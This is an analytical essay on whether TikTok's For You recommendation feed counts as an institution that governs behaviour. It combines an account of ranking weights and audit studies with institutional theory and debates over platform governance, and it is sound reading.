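# Recommendation feeds as institutions: whether systems such as TikTok's For You feed govern behaviour

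## How TikTok's feed chooses videos, and what an institution is

TikTok is an app for watching and posting short videos, with more than a billion users a month. It opens on the For You feed, an endless stream of videos that software picks for each user. Scholars disagree about whether a feed like this is an institution, meaning something that shapes conduct as laws, markets or the press do, or only a product that a company runs and its users enjoy. They disagree partly about how the feed works and partly about what "institution" means.

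The software behind the feed is a recommender system, which predicts what each person will respond to and chooses or orders items accordingly. The feed is the resulting stream of items for one person. Both are distinct from the platform company, which owns and runs the service. ByteDance, a Chinese company, launched TikTok in 2017 as the international counterpart of its domestic app Douyin, and a separate US entity took over the American service in January 2026.

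Older social media feeds mostly showed people posts from friends and accounts they followed, while TikTok's For You feed draws on the whole service. Common Sense Media's *Recommended Content in TikTok* cites a 2021 Wall Street Journal estimate that recommendations supply 90 to 95% of what TikTok users see. YPulse's *Once TikTok's algorithm learns users' vibe* (2025) cites an October 2025 Washington Post analysis of viewing data from more than 1,000 users, which found that about nine in ten videos came from creators the viewer did not follow.

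### From upload to screen

TikTok describes the process in a public guide to its recommender system. Automated tools and human moderators first check uploads. They remove videos that break the company's rules, and they keep some others on the service but out of the feed because the content does not suit a broad audience. Videos from account holders under 16 never enter the feed. The remaining videos form the pool.

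The system retrieves a shortlist from the pool for each viewer, since scoring every eligible video for every viewer would take too much computing. TikTok describes the shortlist's size only as "a large number of videos". *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) summarises earlier work on ByteDance's methods that describes the same order, in which a "recall" step gathers candidates that fit the viewer's preferences and a ranking step then sorts them.

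Machine-learning models then estimate how likely the viewer is to like each shortlisted video, comment on it, share it, finish it, skip it, follow its author, tap its soundtrack or mark it "Not Interested", and how long the viewer will spend on it. These responses, when measured, are called engagement. The models use the viewer's record (videos watched, finished, liked and skipped, accounts followed), details of the video such as its length, hashtags, soundtrack and time of posting, and settings such as region and language. They also use other people's behaviour. If a stranger has engaged with two videos that the viewer also engaged with, the system may predict that the viewer will engage with a third video the stranger engaged with.

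The system combines the predictions into one score per video and ranks the shortlist by score. The feed is mostly the top of that list, with some adjustments. If several high-scoring videos resemble one another, for instance because they use the same sound, the system replaces some of them. It also applies other rules at various points, including one that ensures a feed includes creators from the viewer's region. TikTok (2023) adds that the feed will not usually show two videos in a row by the same creator, and that it sometimes includes a video with no visible link to the viewer's interests. The company says it includes these videos because viewers may discover something they like and because their reactions help it learn what is popular with a wider audience. Engineers call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means showing viewers what their past behaviour suggests they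 will like.

The system uses what the viewer does with each video, such as finishing it, swiping away after one second or sharing it, to make later predictions. The viewer doesn't have to state a preference. A new user who doesn't pick topics of interest first sees a general selection of popular videos, which begins to narrow with their first likes, comments and replays.

The same process determines which creators find an audience. According to the company's 2023 post, neither follower count nor earlier hits are direct factors in ranking, although accounts with many followers tend to collect more views anyway. *#TulsaFlop* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2020) analysed 80,682 videos by 616 users who had urged people to book seats at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and stay away. Plays correlated closely with likes (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match) and much less closely with the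 author's follower count (0.48). The top 1% of videos took 76% of all plays, while 86% of videos had 1,000 plays or fewer. The correlation with likes cannot show that likes caused the plays, since a video that more people see also has more chances to collect likes, but the weaker link with followers fits the company's account. Some analysts suppose that each new upload goes to a small test audience and reaches a bigger one only if the response passes a threshold, but this remains a hypothesis.

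### The score and its weights

The clearest public evidence of how predictions become a score dates from December 2021. Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, reported for The New York Times on an internal document, "TikTok Algo 101". Engineers in Beijing had written it for colleagues without technical training, and an employee disturbed by the spread of videos that could encourage self-harm gave it to the newspaper, according to *What Makes TikTok Tick*. The engineers listed four goals: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". They also wrote down a formula, which Gizmodo Australia reproduced:

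P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times did not define the letters. *What Makes TikTok Tick* interprets each P as a predicted probability, E as an expected amount of viewing, and each V as the value the company attaches to the corresponding response. The V terms are ranking weights, which set how much each predicted response counts in an item's score. We Got This Covered quotes the engineers as calling the formula "highly simplified" and adding that the real one is much more complicated but follows the same logic.

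An invented example shows what the weights do. It leaves out the last term, so a video's score is 10 times the chance of a like, plus 30 times the chance of a comment, plus 1 for each second the viewer is likely to watch. One person's shortlist has two videos, a clip of a kitchen accident and a short lecture on Roman roads.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Expected seconds | Score at 1 per second | Score at 0.1 per second |
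|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 0.05 | 0.002 | 25 | 25.56 | 3.06 |
| Lecture | 0.20 | 0.01 | 12 | 14.30 | 3.50 |

At the original weights, the clip scores 0.5 for likes, 0.06 for comments and 25 for seconds watched, and the lecture scores 2, 0.3 and 12. The viewer is four times as likely to like the lecture and five times as likely to comment on it, but the clip still wins by 25.56 to 14.3 because the predicted seconds are much larger numbers than the chances of a like or a comment. If the weight on seconds is cut to 0.1, the lecture wins by 3.5 to 3.06. The order flips at a weight of about 0.13, with the same viewer, videos and predictions. Better predictions cannot settle the choice of weights, because the right weights depend on what the feed is supposed to achieve.

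FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021) quotes Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the document for the Times and called the engine "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". He attributed the company's advantage to the volume of its data, its highly engaged users and a setting in which people are happy to watch whatever the software recommends.

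Later disclosures add detail but don't give the numerical weights. TikTok (2022) introduced a tool called "Why this video", which lets viewers tap a clip to see reasons it appeared, such as past likes or popularity in the region. Researchers who tested the explanations with automated accounts found that many were generic and some referred to actions the account had never taken, so the tool's value is doubtful. In the 2023 post the company gave one comparison of weights: finishing a longer video counts for more than the viewer and creator being in the same country. It also acknowledged that it reassesses the factors and weights over time. In March 2025 Douyin opened a website on its recommendation principles, which EqualOcean's *TikTok Reveals Algorithm Principles for the First Time* (2025) covered under a headline that names the wrong app. Douyin's system also centres on a model that estimates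 the probability of each kind of behaviour, which Pandaily lists as clicks, views, likes, shares and favourites.

*Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025), a technical paper from the industry, describes a design in which a prediction module estimates watch time, likes, shares and so on, and a decision module gives each estimate its own coefficient and combines them. As in the invented example, the same kinds of prediction are weighted differently depending on whom the ranking serves. When it serves creators, watch time counts for less, because creators cannot perceive how long people watched.

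Some companies no longer rely on a simple weighted sum. He, Xu and Hu (2025), in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*, describe a trained model that replaces the sum at Kuaishou, a Chinese rival of Douyin, and compares the candidate videos with one another. It was hard to choose what to train the model on, because no single signal fully captures whether a user is satisfied. After the launch, total time in the app rose by 1.39% and a seven-day measure of user retention by 0.196%, and the team considered both substantial gains. A trained model can replace hand-set weights, but somebody still decides which behaviour counts as success.

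### What outside tests have found

Because TikTok does not publish its weights, outsiders have to infer which signals matter. Some run sock puppets, which are automated accounts that follow a script, usually in pairs that differ in a single action. Others collect viewing histories that real users download from the company and donate.

Boeker and Urman ran the sock-puppet design between June and August 2021, with 39 completed scenarios and 30,436 different posts. One account in each pair liked certain videos, followed creators or watched some videos for longer, while its twin only scrolled. Even two identical accounts that only scrolled saw different posts about two-thirds of the time, so the researchers had to measure every effect against that background. Following a creator changed the feed most. Likes and watch time had such similar effects that the paper ranks likes higher in its abstract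 and watch time higher in its results section.

Donated histories seemed to confirm that deliberate actions matter. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analysed the 220 of 347 donors who had at least 1,000 recommendations. They labelled a video as personalised if it matched something in the viewer's earlier behaviour, such as a hashtag shared with a recently liked clip. After allowing for chance matches, they concluded that the system was exploiting known interests in 30 to 50% of the first 1,000 videos. They also compared the 40 people with the most personalised feeds and the 40 with the least. The most personalised group liked 14% of its videos, against 3% for the least personalised, and 30% of its videos came from followed accounts, against 2%. The gap in watching was smaller, with the most personalised group watching 93% of each video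 on average and the least personalised 84%.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because likes and follows helped determine which videos were labelled "personalised". A person who likes many videos will therefore, other things equal, have more videos with that label. The researchers acknowledge that the measure depends partly on the factors they were testing. The 30 to 50% estimate avoids this circularity, but it will miss any personalisation that leaves no trace in hashtags, creators or recorded actions.

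By early 2025 the ranking of signals appeared to have changed. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated the earlier bot experiments in January and February of that year and found that watching was the strongest signal and following the second strongest. Playing a video through four times had a strong effect, while stopping before the end had little. Likes mattered when the account liked videos on consistent themes. When it liked videos at random, the system seemed to respond by exploring.

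Their own checks give reasons for caution about these results. When they requested the accounts' stored data, the watch history was almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same gap, while actions in the mobile app were recorded normally. A bot that clicks "follow" in a browser may therefore send no signal, which would make watching look more influential by comparison. Some of the measured differences were also only one or two percentage points, and switching to another measure of similarity could reverse a finding. TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the experiment and 15 more afterwards, even though the EU's Digital Services Act provides for research of this kind. Regulators have also examined the For You feed under the Act.

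Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran the mobile app on emulated phones rather than using the website. They also found a way to copy one account's viewing history into another, which let them treat accounts with the same history differently and compare the results. They ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. An account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in the feed, watching only those on the topic. In the runs they plot, 44.5% of the feed was on topic for cooking and for betting, and 38% for fitness. For accounts that skipped every video, the figures were 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% for each of the other topics.

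The researchers then tried to undo the effect. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not Interested", which is about the share in an unpersonalised feed. Across all 15 runs, the button worked better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five. So the button works, but users have to know that it is in the share menu or behind a long press on the video.

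Finally, some accounts went back to watching the topic. For accounts that had spent 200 videos skipping it, the topic came back in significant numbers in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. It returned less often for accounts that had used the button. The researchers call this a relapse. The word suits a person trying to give up betting, but these accounts had resumed watching, and a system built to follow behaviour would be expected to respond. The experiment shows that asking to see less of a topic has limited effect once the user starts watching it again.

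Some topics may also be harder to remove from a feed than others. The Washington Post analysed 14.8 million videos from the histories of nearly 900 American users, comparing the 50 videos before a given clip with the 50 after it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) reports that it took 1.3 skips on average to cancel the effect of watching one full video about cats or politics, and 2.2 for one about mental health. A TikTok spokesperson called the method incomplete and denied that it reflects how the system works. The data come from ordinary use, with no matched accounts, so the gap could reflect differences in who watches mental health videos as well as how the feed ranks them. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the newspaper, suggested that people may want the topic only some of the time.

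The system's response to users takes time to show. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, studied 68 people using their own accounts in ten-minute sessions, along with donated histories covering 2.65 million videos. Many users believe that a like or share immediately changes what comes next. The study found no such immediate effect, although feeds did become more individual over the longer run. The sessions took place in a desktop browser, where likes may not register properly, which could explain part of the result. When the researchers secretly hid a few randomly chosen videos from one of each participant's two sessions, satisfaction dropped, which suggests that the order of the videos matters as well as the selection. All of the data predate the American change of ownership.

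The tests do not settle the exact ranking of signals, which may change as the company keeps adjusting the weights. They all show that watching a video, without liking, following or commenting, is enough to change what a person sees next. Watching a video is also harder to undo than following an account.

### Four meanings of "institution"

In everyday English, an institution can be a bank, a prison, marriage or a much-loved café. Social scientists have tried to define the term more precisely, but their definitions differ.

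The best-known definition comes from the economist Douglass North, who described institutions as "the rules of the game in a society" in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990). He meant written rules such as statutes and contracts, unwritten ones such as customs and codes of conduct, and the ways people enforce both. When someone rents a flat, for example, the law on deposits and eviction, the custom of giving notice in writing and the court that hears disputes all constrain what landlord and tenant can do to each other.

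North separated the rules from the players. An organisation, in his sense, is a group of people with a common purpose, such as a firm, a trade union, a political party or a school. A letting agency and a tenants' association are organisations that act within the rules of renting. They also try to change those rules, by lobbying for a new statute or drafting a standard contract that others copy, and much of North's account of institutional change concerns how organisations and rules shape each other. The distinction is easy to lose because organisations can also make rules. A letting agency that bans pets in its flats is still an organisation, but the ban is one of the rules its tenants rent under.

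The agency is governing when it writes and enforces the ban. Governance means setting rules for other people's conduct, applying them to cases and enforcing them. States do this, but so do employers, churches and residents' committees. Governance is narrower than influence, since a wet summer changes how thousands of people spend their weekends without governing them.

The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen define institutions by practices as much as by rules. Their definition, quoted in Almeida's *Algorithmic Institutionalism* (2024), begins with "a relatively enduring collection of rules and organized practices". These are embedded in shared meanings and resources, and they persist when individuals come and go, tastes shift and outside circumstances change. Over ten years, for example, a secondary school loses every pupil and most of its teachers, and may change its head twice,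 but it keeps its timetable, register, exams and ideas about what a teacher may ask of a child. On this view, people follow institutional rules largely because they see them as appropriate to their role. A teacher marks the register because that is what teachers do, and seldom weighs the penalty for leaving it blank. In North's account, by contrast, people mostly treat rules as constraints on pursuing their own ends.

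In *Institutions and Organizations*, first published in 1995, the sociologist Richard Scott named three supports for institutions. The regulative support consists of rules, monitoring and penalties. The normative support consists of values and norms (shared expectations about how people ought to behave). The cultural-cognitive support consists of common assumptions that make a practice seem natural, or even make it thinkable. Marriage rests on all three. The state registers it and punishes bigamy, relatives and friends expect the couple to look after each other, and almost everyone at a wedding knows without being told what is happening and what the two people will be to each other afterwards.

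Norms differ from habits in that people expect each other to follow them. If most people in an office happen to eat lunch at one o'clock, a colleague who eats at noon does nothing wrong. But if they expect each other to stay quiet in the library, someone who takes a phone call there will get looks, and will probably understand why. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) that people follow a norm because they believe that others follow it and that others think they should. A change in what many people do is therefore not evidence of a new norm unless there is also evidence that they expect it of each other.

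The philosopher John Searle asked the more basic question of how things like money and presidents can exist at all. His answer, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), has the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a printed slip of paper counts as a twenty-pound note in Britain. The note can buy groceries because people jointly treat it as money, not because of its physical properties. Searle came to call this attitude collective recognition. The status brings rights and duties, so a debtor can settle with the note and the creditor ought to accept it. Recognition does not require approval, since someone who despises the monetary system still takes the note as payment and expects shops to do the same. Searle also distinguished rules that regulate an activity that would exist anyway, such as a speed limit, from rules that create the activity, such as the rules of chess. He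 saw institutions as systems of rules of the second kind.

The definitions apply differently to a high-street bank. North would call the bank an organisation and look for the institution in deposit law and lending customs. March and Olsen's definition could include the bank's lasting routines, such as its loan committees and ways of dealing with customers. Scott would look at the regulator's rules, what people think a banker owes a customer, and the assumption that money belongs in a bank. Searle would ask what counts as a deposit and who has to recognise it as one before the bank owes anyone anything.

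## The view that recommendation algorithms are institutions

Scholars who call recommendation algorithms institutions start from the view, shared by most theorists, that institutions restrict some actions and make others possible. They add that software does the same. A law against copying films deters people from copying a disc, while copy protection on the disc stops them. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularised this idea in 1999 with the phrase "code is law".

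In *Technologies as Institutions* (2012), Christian Katzenbach applied the idea that technologies are institutions to the study of media policy. Researchers in that field had begun to look beyond the state and its laws to a wider mix of regulators, but he thought they overlooked the technology on which the media depend. He argued that technology is political because its design makes some behaviour easy and some difficult or impossible, and because people disagree about what the design should be, so purely technical logic doesn't determine it. His examples were net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike), copyright and the blocking of websites. In each dispute, people are trying to regulate a technology that already limits what they can do.

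Katzenbach concluded that technical architectures are "essential and shapeable elements of the institutional environment". This is weaker than calling them institutions. A courtroom's layout is also part of the environment in which a trial takes place, but few people would call it an institution. He was also writing about technologies in general, not about algorithms. HIIG's *Governance between norms discourse and technology*, a summary of his thesis from a Berlin research institute, similarly describes governance as negotiating rules and mutual expectations, with media technologies as one part of it alongside law, norms and public debate. Metaviews (2016), a series of online essays, attributes to him the stronger claim that algorithms are institutions and uses Facebook's news feed to illustrate it.

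The American media scholar Philip Napoli described the algorithm as an institution in the title of a 2013 working paper, *The Algorithm as Institution*. The journal article that followed, *Automated media* (2014), was more cautious and proposed institutional theory as a "potentially useful analytical framework" for research on algorithms in the media. Napoli drew on the sociologist Ronald Jepperson, whose definition of institutions includes informal routines and guidelines as well as formal rules. On that definition, an algorithm can be institutional without a statute or a public office behind it.

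Napoli argues that algorithms affect both media audiences and media companies. They help audiences navigate a large and fragmented supply of media, but leave things out in the process. For companies, they predict demand and sometimes produce content. A studio that relies on these predictions will turn down some series it would otherwise have made. In a passage that Metaviews quotes, Napoli writes that algorithms therefore "facilitate and constrain the behaviors and cognitions" of media organisations and users. He calls this the "institutionality" of algorithms, a word that allows for differences of degree.

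TikTok's ranking affects both viewers and creators. Viewers choose among the videos it shows them, and creators learn from their play counts which videos find an audience. A creator who wants more plays has a reason to make more videos like those. *Isomorphism through algorithms* (2018) extends the argument to whole industries that grow more alike because they depend on a company such as Facebook.

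### Algorithms compared with the mass media

In *Governance by Algorithms* (2016), Natascha Just and Michael Latzer tried to explain how limits on individual choices could add up to social order. The communication researchers, from the University of Zurich, studied what they call algorithmic selection, in which software automatically assigns relevance to some pieces of information over others. They drew on a survey of more than 80 internet services, which they sorted into nine functions, including recommendation, search, filtering, credit scoring and the allocation of advertising.

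They define institutions as norms and rules that affect behaviour on both the supply and demand sides, limiting some activities while creating "new room for maneuver". They argue that algorithmic selection directs scarce attention towards some things at the expense of others. What people attend to influences what they think about, how they think about it and then how they act. Over a whole population, this affects culture, knowledge and norms. They also argue that people need a shared picture of reality to coordinate and cooperate, so software that helps to form that picture is a source of social order.

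Just and Latzer don't think the software governs behaviour alone. Developers write it, self-learning systems modify it, and users change it through their behaviour while it changes what they do. Law, markets and social pressures influence both developers and users. They call this co-evolution, or "simultaneously designing and being designed". The idea lets them avoid claiming either that technology determines society or that society fully determines technology. An algorithm can therefore be both an institution and an instrument of the company that runs it.

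Newspapers and broadcasters also affect people's picture of reality through what they select. Just and Latzer see personalisation as one of two main differences between their selection and that of algorithms. An editor selects for a general public, usually with some delay, and knows that public from polls or from meters in selected households. Algorithms select for each person in real time, using that person's past behaviour and other people's. Audiences therefore supply some of the data for the selection, whether or not they mean to.

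The other difference is who sets the criteria. In the traditional media, journalists and mostly national organisations set them, and the public expected them to meet standards of social responsibility, especially in public broadcasting. Global technology companies now set most of the criteria, mainly for commercial ends. All ten of the most visited websites in July 2015 used algorithmic selection, and only Wikipedia belonged to a non-profit organisation. For seven of the ten, algorithmic selection was part of the core service, meaning that its results were the product people wanted. Just and Latzer counted YouTube's recommendations as a supporting function at the time. On TikTok, recommendations are the main product, so the argument applies to it more directly than to many of the services they surveyed.

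Just and Latzer conclude that algorithmic selection tends to make people's picture of reality more individualised and commercial, increase inequality and loosen the ties between media and particular countries. They also expect it to be less transparent, controllable and predictable than selection by the mass media. Even engineers may not know what their own systems will select. Just and Latzer compare the software with a member of parliament, who acts for others but has some freedom to decide. A television transmitter, by contrast, only extends the reach of the people who use it.

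The survey can show how widespread algorithmic selection is, but not how much it changes what people think or do. Latzer and Just (2020), in *Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet*, acknowledged that the evidence on filter bubbles (feeds that mostly show people views like their own) was inconclusive, and found little research on the risks people actually experience. The claim that shaping attention also shapes action and social order is therefore partly a hypothesis.

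If social order depends on a shared picture of reality, a system that gives everyone a different picture might weaken that order. Just and Latzer raise this problem themselves and worry about its consequences for democracy. One possible answer is that TikTok users share a ranking process even though they see different videos. Creators in Leeds and Manila may have little content in common, but they still have to reckon with the same kinds of measured response. The ranking process would then be a better candidate for an institution than the picture of the world it produces.

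### The argument for algorithmic institutions

The political scientists Ricardo Fabrino Mendonça and Fernando Filgueiras and the computer scientist Virgílio Almeida, all Brazilian, developed the fullest version of the view. In the introduction to their book *Algorithmic Institutionalism* (2023), they argue that algorithms change existing institutions and can also be institutions themselves. In their view, algorithms are institutions to the extent that they frame the settings in which people interact and induce or constrain behaviour "with collective consequences".

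In a review of the Brazilian edition for the São Paulo research magazine Pesquisa FAPESP (2026), the computer scientist Fabio Kon writes that the three scholars want to avoid treating algorithms as either independent beings or neutral tools, and that they see algorithms as both structures and forms of agency. An electoral system is a useful comparison because it doesn't determine how anyone votes, but it affects which parties have a realistic chance and therefore which choices seem worthwhile. People designed it and can change it, although a voter on polling day has to take it as given.

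Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida think that recommender systems frame choices in a similar way. The systems show people some ideas and products and rank them, which gives people a shortcut for deciding. Users still choose, but from a selection produced by someone else's rules. TikTok users can search for a video or follow its creator, so the feed does not remove every alternative, but it makes some videos much easier to come across than others.

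They also argue that algorithms allocate resources and power. Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida (2025), in *Algoritmos, desidentificação e infrapolítica da resistência*, an article on how people resist algorithms, cite a system that some hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra help. It used past spending on a patient's care as a measure of need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the system underestimated how ill they were, and they had to be sicker than white patients to be referred for help. A feed usually allocates viewers' attention, which is less vital, but the choice of measure still matters because the ranking weights affect which creators receive that attention.

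The three scholars describe a whole platform as a broader institution that contains narrower algorithmic ones. TikTok's rules on accounts and permitted content, such as the ban on feed videos from under-16s, belong to the outer layer, and the recommender system ranks only the content they allow. On this view, each layer may need its own oversight, because changing the content rules would not change the ranking weights.

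Like Just and Latzer, Mendonça and colleagues believe that algorithms and users change together. A system learns from past behaviour and tends to reinforce it, but people can act in ways its designers did not expect. They give the example of the artist Simon Weckert, who pulled a cart holding 99 smartphones through Berlin. Google's software mistook the phones for slow-moving cars and reported a traffic jam that did not exist. More often, people do this on a small scale, by working out which actions lead to which results and adjusting their behaviour.

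### What the book says about recommenders

Recommendation is one of the book's three case studies, along with public security and digital government. Almeida summarised the chapter in a lecture in March 2024. It starts from the point that nobody could find relevant content, products or services on today's internet without tools that make some of them visible. Companies build recommender systems to monitor behaviour and compete for attention, and these systems set the conditions in which people form their preferences. The chapter therefore questions the assumption that a recommender only detects what somebody already wants.

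Almeida uses dating apps to illustrate informal rules about what a social relationship permits. On Tinder either person could make the first move, while on Bumble only women could start a conversation. These rules guide conduct, but they are a poor example for recommendation algorithms because Bumble's rule would still apply if the app showed profiles in random order. They are stronger evidence that the app, the outer layer in the scholars' scheme, is an institution.

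The chapter also covers gaming, meaning attempts to get round the rules to gain visibility, avoid censorship or inflate a reputation. Almeida identifies disinformation and extremist content as consequences. Gaming supports the view that recommenders have rules, since people can only exploit a rule that operates with some regularity. But it doesn't show that people regard the rule as binding.

Almeida's gravest example is Amnesty International's analysis of how Meta's business practices and content-shaping algorithms together led to discrimination and violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. He uses it to illustrate what the book calls the discursive dimension of algorithms, or their part in what people say and hear about one another. If Amnesty is right, recommendation can have severe collective consequences. The case does not separate the effect of the algorithms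 from that of the company's decisions, because Amnesty analysed the two together.

Edesio Fernandes (2024), in *Book Review- Algorithmic Institutionalism*, takes the argument further by comparing algorithms with laws that create rights and obligations but mostly bypass democratic decision-making. The comparison fits software that decides who receives welfare better than it fits a video feed, because someone who swipes past a TikTok video has not broken an obligation. The three scholars' own case for democratic control needs only the weaker claim that algorithms influence collective life.

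### The main premise and the speed bump

Applied to recommender systems, the argument has four premises:

1. A recommender system applies rules that people have made, or that software has learned in pursuit of goals people set.
2. By selecting and ordering items, it structures the choices of its users.
3. It does this for so many people that it has collective consequences, such as which subjects the public notices and which creators find an audience.
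4. Any set of rules that structures people's choices with collective consequences is an institution. (This premise carries the most weight.)

Therefore, a recommender system is an institution.

TikTok's own description of its ranking supports the claim that the system applies rules, and the experiments with automated accounts show that it changes which videos people can easily choose. How large the collective consequences are is an empirical question. But even someone who accepts that they are large can deny that structuring choices on a large scale is enough to make something an institution. They might think an institution also needs norms or collective recognition. Almeida himself used March and Olsen's more demanding definition in his lecture, but the central argument of the book's introduction relies on a looser one.

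The looser definition seems to let in too much. Speed bumps make drivers slow down, and a town with many of them may have fewer serious accidents. A supermarket that puts milk at the back and sweets by the till affects what thousands of people buy. In both cases somebody has deliberately structured other people's choices, with collective consequences. Yet people would normally call traffic law, and perhaps shopping, an institution, but not the bump or the position of the milk. The study of libraries, archives and museums in *Governing social practice* suggests another classification. It treats technologies as ways of structuring social relations that "complement and occasionally compete with institutional modes of governance", so a technology can be powerful without being an institution.

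Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida could reply that a speed bump applies no general rule to new cases. A highway authority made one decision, and the bump has the same effect on every car. A recommender system classifies people, treats them differently and revises its predictions in response to what they do. This reply works for the speed bump but less well for shops, because a supermarket with a loyalty scheme can also classify its customers, send them different discounts and learn from what they buy.

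A better reply is their claim that algorithms, like other institutions, help to define people's identities and what counts as appropriate conduct. Suppose a creator cuts the slow opening from a video because slow openings get fewer plays. She is adjusting to the ranking much as a driver slows for a speed bump. If she also comes to think that a slow opening is unprofessional, and other creators criticise her for using one, the ranking has become part of a norm. Shoppers rarely criticise one another in this way over where a shop puts the milk.

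This reply makes the argument more plausible but also more demanding. The argument now requires a system to influence what people expect of one another as well as structure their choices, and view counts or changes in viewing habits cannot establish that influence. Whether a feed has it might also differ between creators, who discuss what a good video looks like, and viewers, who may never think about the ranking.

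The scholars could instead use their idea of layers and say that the speed bump is part of the institution of traffic law, and the milk display part of the shop. A critic could reply that the recommender system is likewise part of TikTok, not an institution in its own right. The scholars would then have to show that the ranking has rules and effects of its own that the company's decisions do not fully explain. Just and Latzer's point about engineers who cannot predict what their systems will select gives them some support, but it is not conclusive, because a company can be responsible for a process without foreseeing each result, as a lottery operator is.

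## The view that companies govern and the feed is their tool

Many scholars hold companies responsible, arguing that people and firms govern and that a feed only carries out their decisions. De Seta and Friedman (2025) put this view bluntly in *Algorithms Don't Make the Rules*, an essay for the website Tech Policy Press. They compare an algorithm to a cake recipe, which somebody wrote and somebody could change. They argue that technology companies gain when users treat ranking as a mystery, because the companies can then avoid responsibility.

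De Seta and Friedman are concerned with who writes the ranking rules, and they don't want to abolish ranking itself. A feed that shows the newest posts first also follows an algorithm, and they liken it to a newspaper that prints stories in the order reporters filed them. They recommend services such as Bluesky, a social network where users can build their own feeds or adopt ones that other users have built.

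North's distinction between organisations and institutions makes this view more precise. ByteDance is an organisation that writes rules, such as the ban on feed videos from under-16s and the weights on likes and viewing time, and uses the feed to enforce them. Suppose the letting agency that bans pets also installs a camera that recognises dogs and keeps the front door shut. The agency is the organisation, the ban is the rule and the camera is the means of enforcement. A tenant would take a complaint to the agency, and a creator whose videos stop reaching people likewise has a complaint against TikTok. Some American judges have reasoned similarly and treated ranking as the company's own speech.

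If the feed is a tool, the company should be able to change what it shows, and so should a new owner. Several well-reported cases are evidence on the first point, and the transfer of TikTok's American business in January 2026 is a test of the second.

### Companies that do the work of governments

The American legal scholar Kate Klonick described platform companies as private governors in *The New Governors* (2018), an article based partly on interviews with people who had built moderation systems at large platforms. Facebook's early moderators worked from about a page of instructions and their own sense of what felt wrong. As the service grew, the company needed moderators who had never met to reach the same decision about the same photograph, so it wrote long, detailed rules. The result resembled a legal system, in which trained staff applied written rules to cases, passed hard cases upwards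 and revised the rules when they worked badly.

Klonick placed these companies between the state and the people who speak on their services. American law leaves them largely free to remove what they like. She argued that they moderate partly out of a sense of responsibility, but mainly because users leave services that offend them. She worried about accountability, since users have little say in the rules and few ways to challenge a decision.

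Companies that work this way clearly govern. But Klonick wrote mostly about removing posts, and a feed mainly decides how many people see the posts that remain. The communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie connects the two. In *Custodians of the Internet* (2018), he argued that moderation is central to what platforms offer, because a service that removed nothing and promoted nothing would be unusable. In a 2022 article, he examined what he called "reduction", in which a company leaves a post up but recommends it less or not at all. The company writes a policy on "borderline" material, trains software to detect it and lowers its rank. TikTok does this when it keeps a video on the service but out of the For You feed.

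Reduced reach is harder to contest than removal because the person who posted may never learn of it. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, describe it as a real means of governing that outsiders struggle to observe. They cite an American survey on how people conclude that a platform has secretly limited their reach. The most common sign, mentioned by 44%, was a drop in their own engagement, which can have many other causes.

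Vili Lehdonvirta, an economic sociologist, extends the comparison with government to markets. In *Cloud Empires* (2022) he recounts how Pierre Omidyar founded eBay hoping that buyers and sellers would manage their own affairs. Fraud and quarrels soon made that impractical, so the company introduced ratings, then more rules, then staff to settle disputes. Lehdonvirta argues that the big platforms came to decide who may trade, enforce bargains and punish cheats, as states do in ordinary markets, but without answering to the people they govern. An unhappy seller can leave, but she loses her ratings. The comparison fits TikTok's creators better than its viewers, because creators cannot take their followers to another app, while viewers make no bargain by watching a video.

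Companies also choose how tightly to govern. Craigslist, a classified ads site, lets people describe almost any offer in their own words and settle the terms among themselves. Uber sets the fare, and the driver can accept or decline it. One explanation for the difference is that designers treat a market as a calculation, in which users supply information that only they have and software searches for the best match. Designers have more reason to restrict users when a central computer has to do the matching, when they can reduce the information to standard inputs, and when users' interests conflict, so that some would exploit looser rules.

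All three conditions hold for a short-video feed. Ranking needs one central system, watching or swiping away is a very simple input, and creators want views whether or not viewers want their videos. TikTok leaves creators fairly free in what they make, but viewers have almost no influence over selection beyond reacting to what they are shown. This explanation suggests studying Craigslist's users to understand why it works as it does, but starting with TikTok's designers to understand how it distributes attention.

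### Staff and owners who changed the ranking

In January 2023 Emily Baker-White reported in Forbes that staff at TikTok and ByteDance could push chosen videos into For You feeds until they reached a set number of views, a practice staff called heating. She cited internal documents and current and former employees. According to one document, heated videos accounted for about 1 to 2% of daily views. Staff had used heating to attract influencers and brands, and some had broken company rules by heating their own videos or those of people close to them. TikTok did not label heated videos for viewers, although it labels advertisements.

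TikTok did not deny the practice. It said it promoted some videos to vary what people see and to introduce celebrities and new artists, that only a few people in the United States could approve this for American users, and that such videos made up about 0.002% of those in For You feeds. TikTok's figure and the document's could both be right, since TikTok's counts videos and the document's counts views. If 0.002% of videos received 1 to 2% of views, a heated video drew 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average one.

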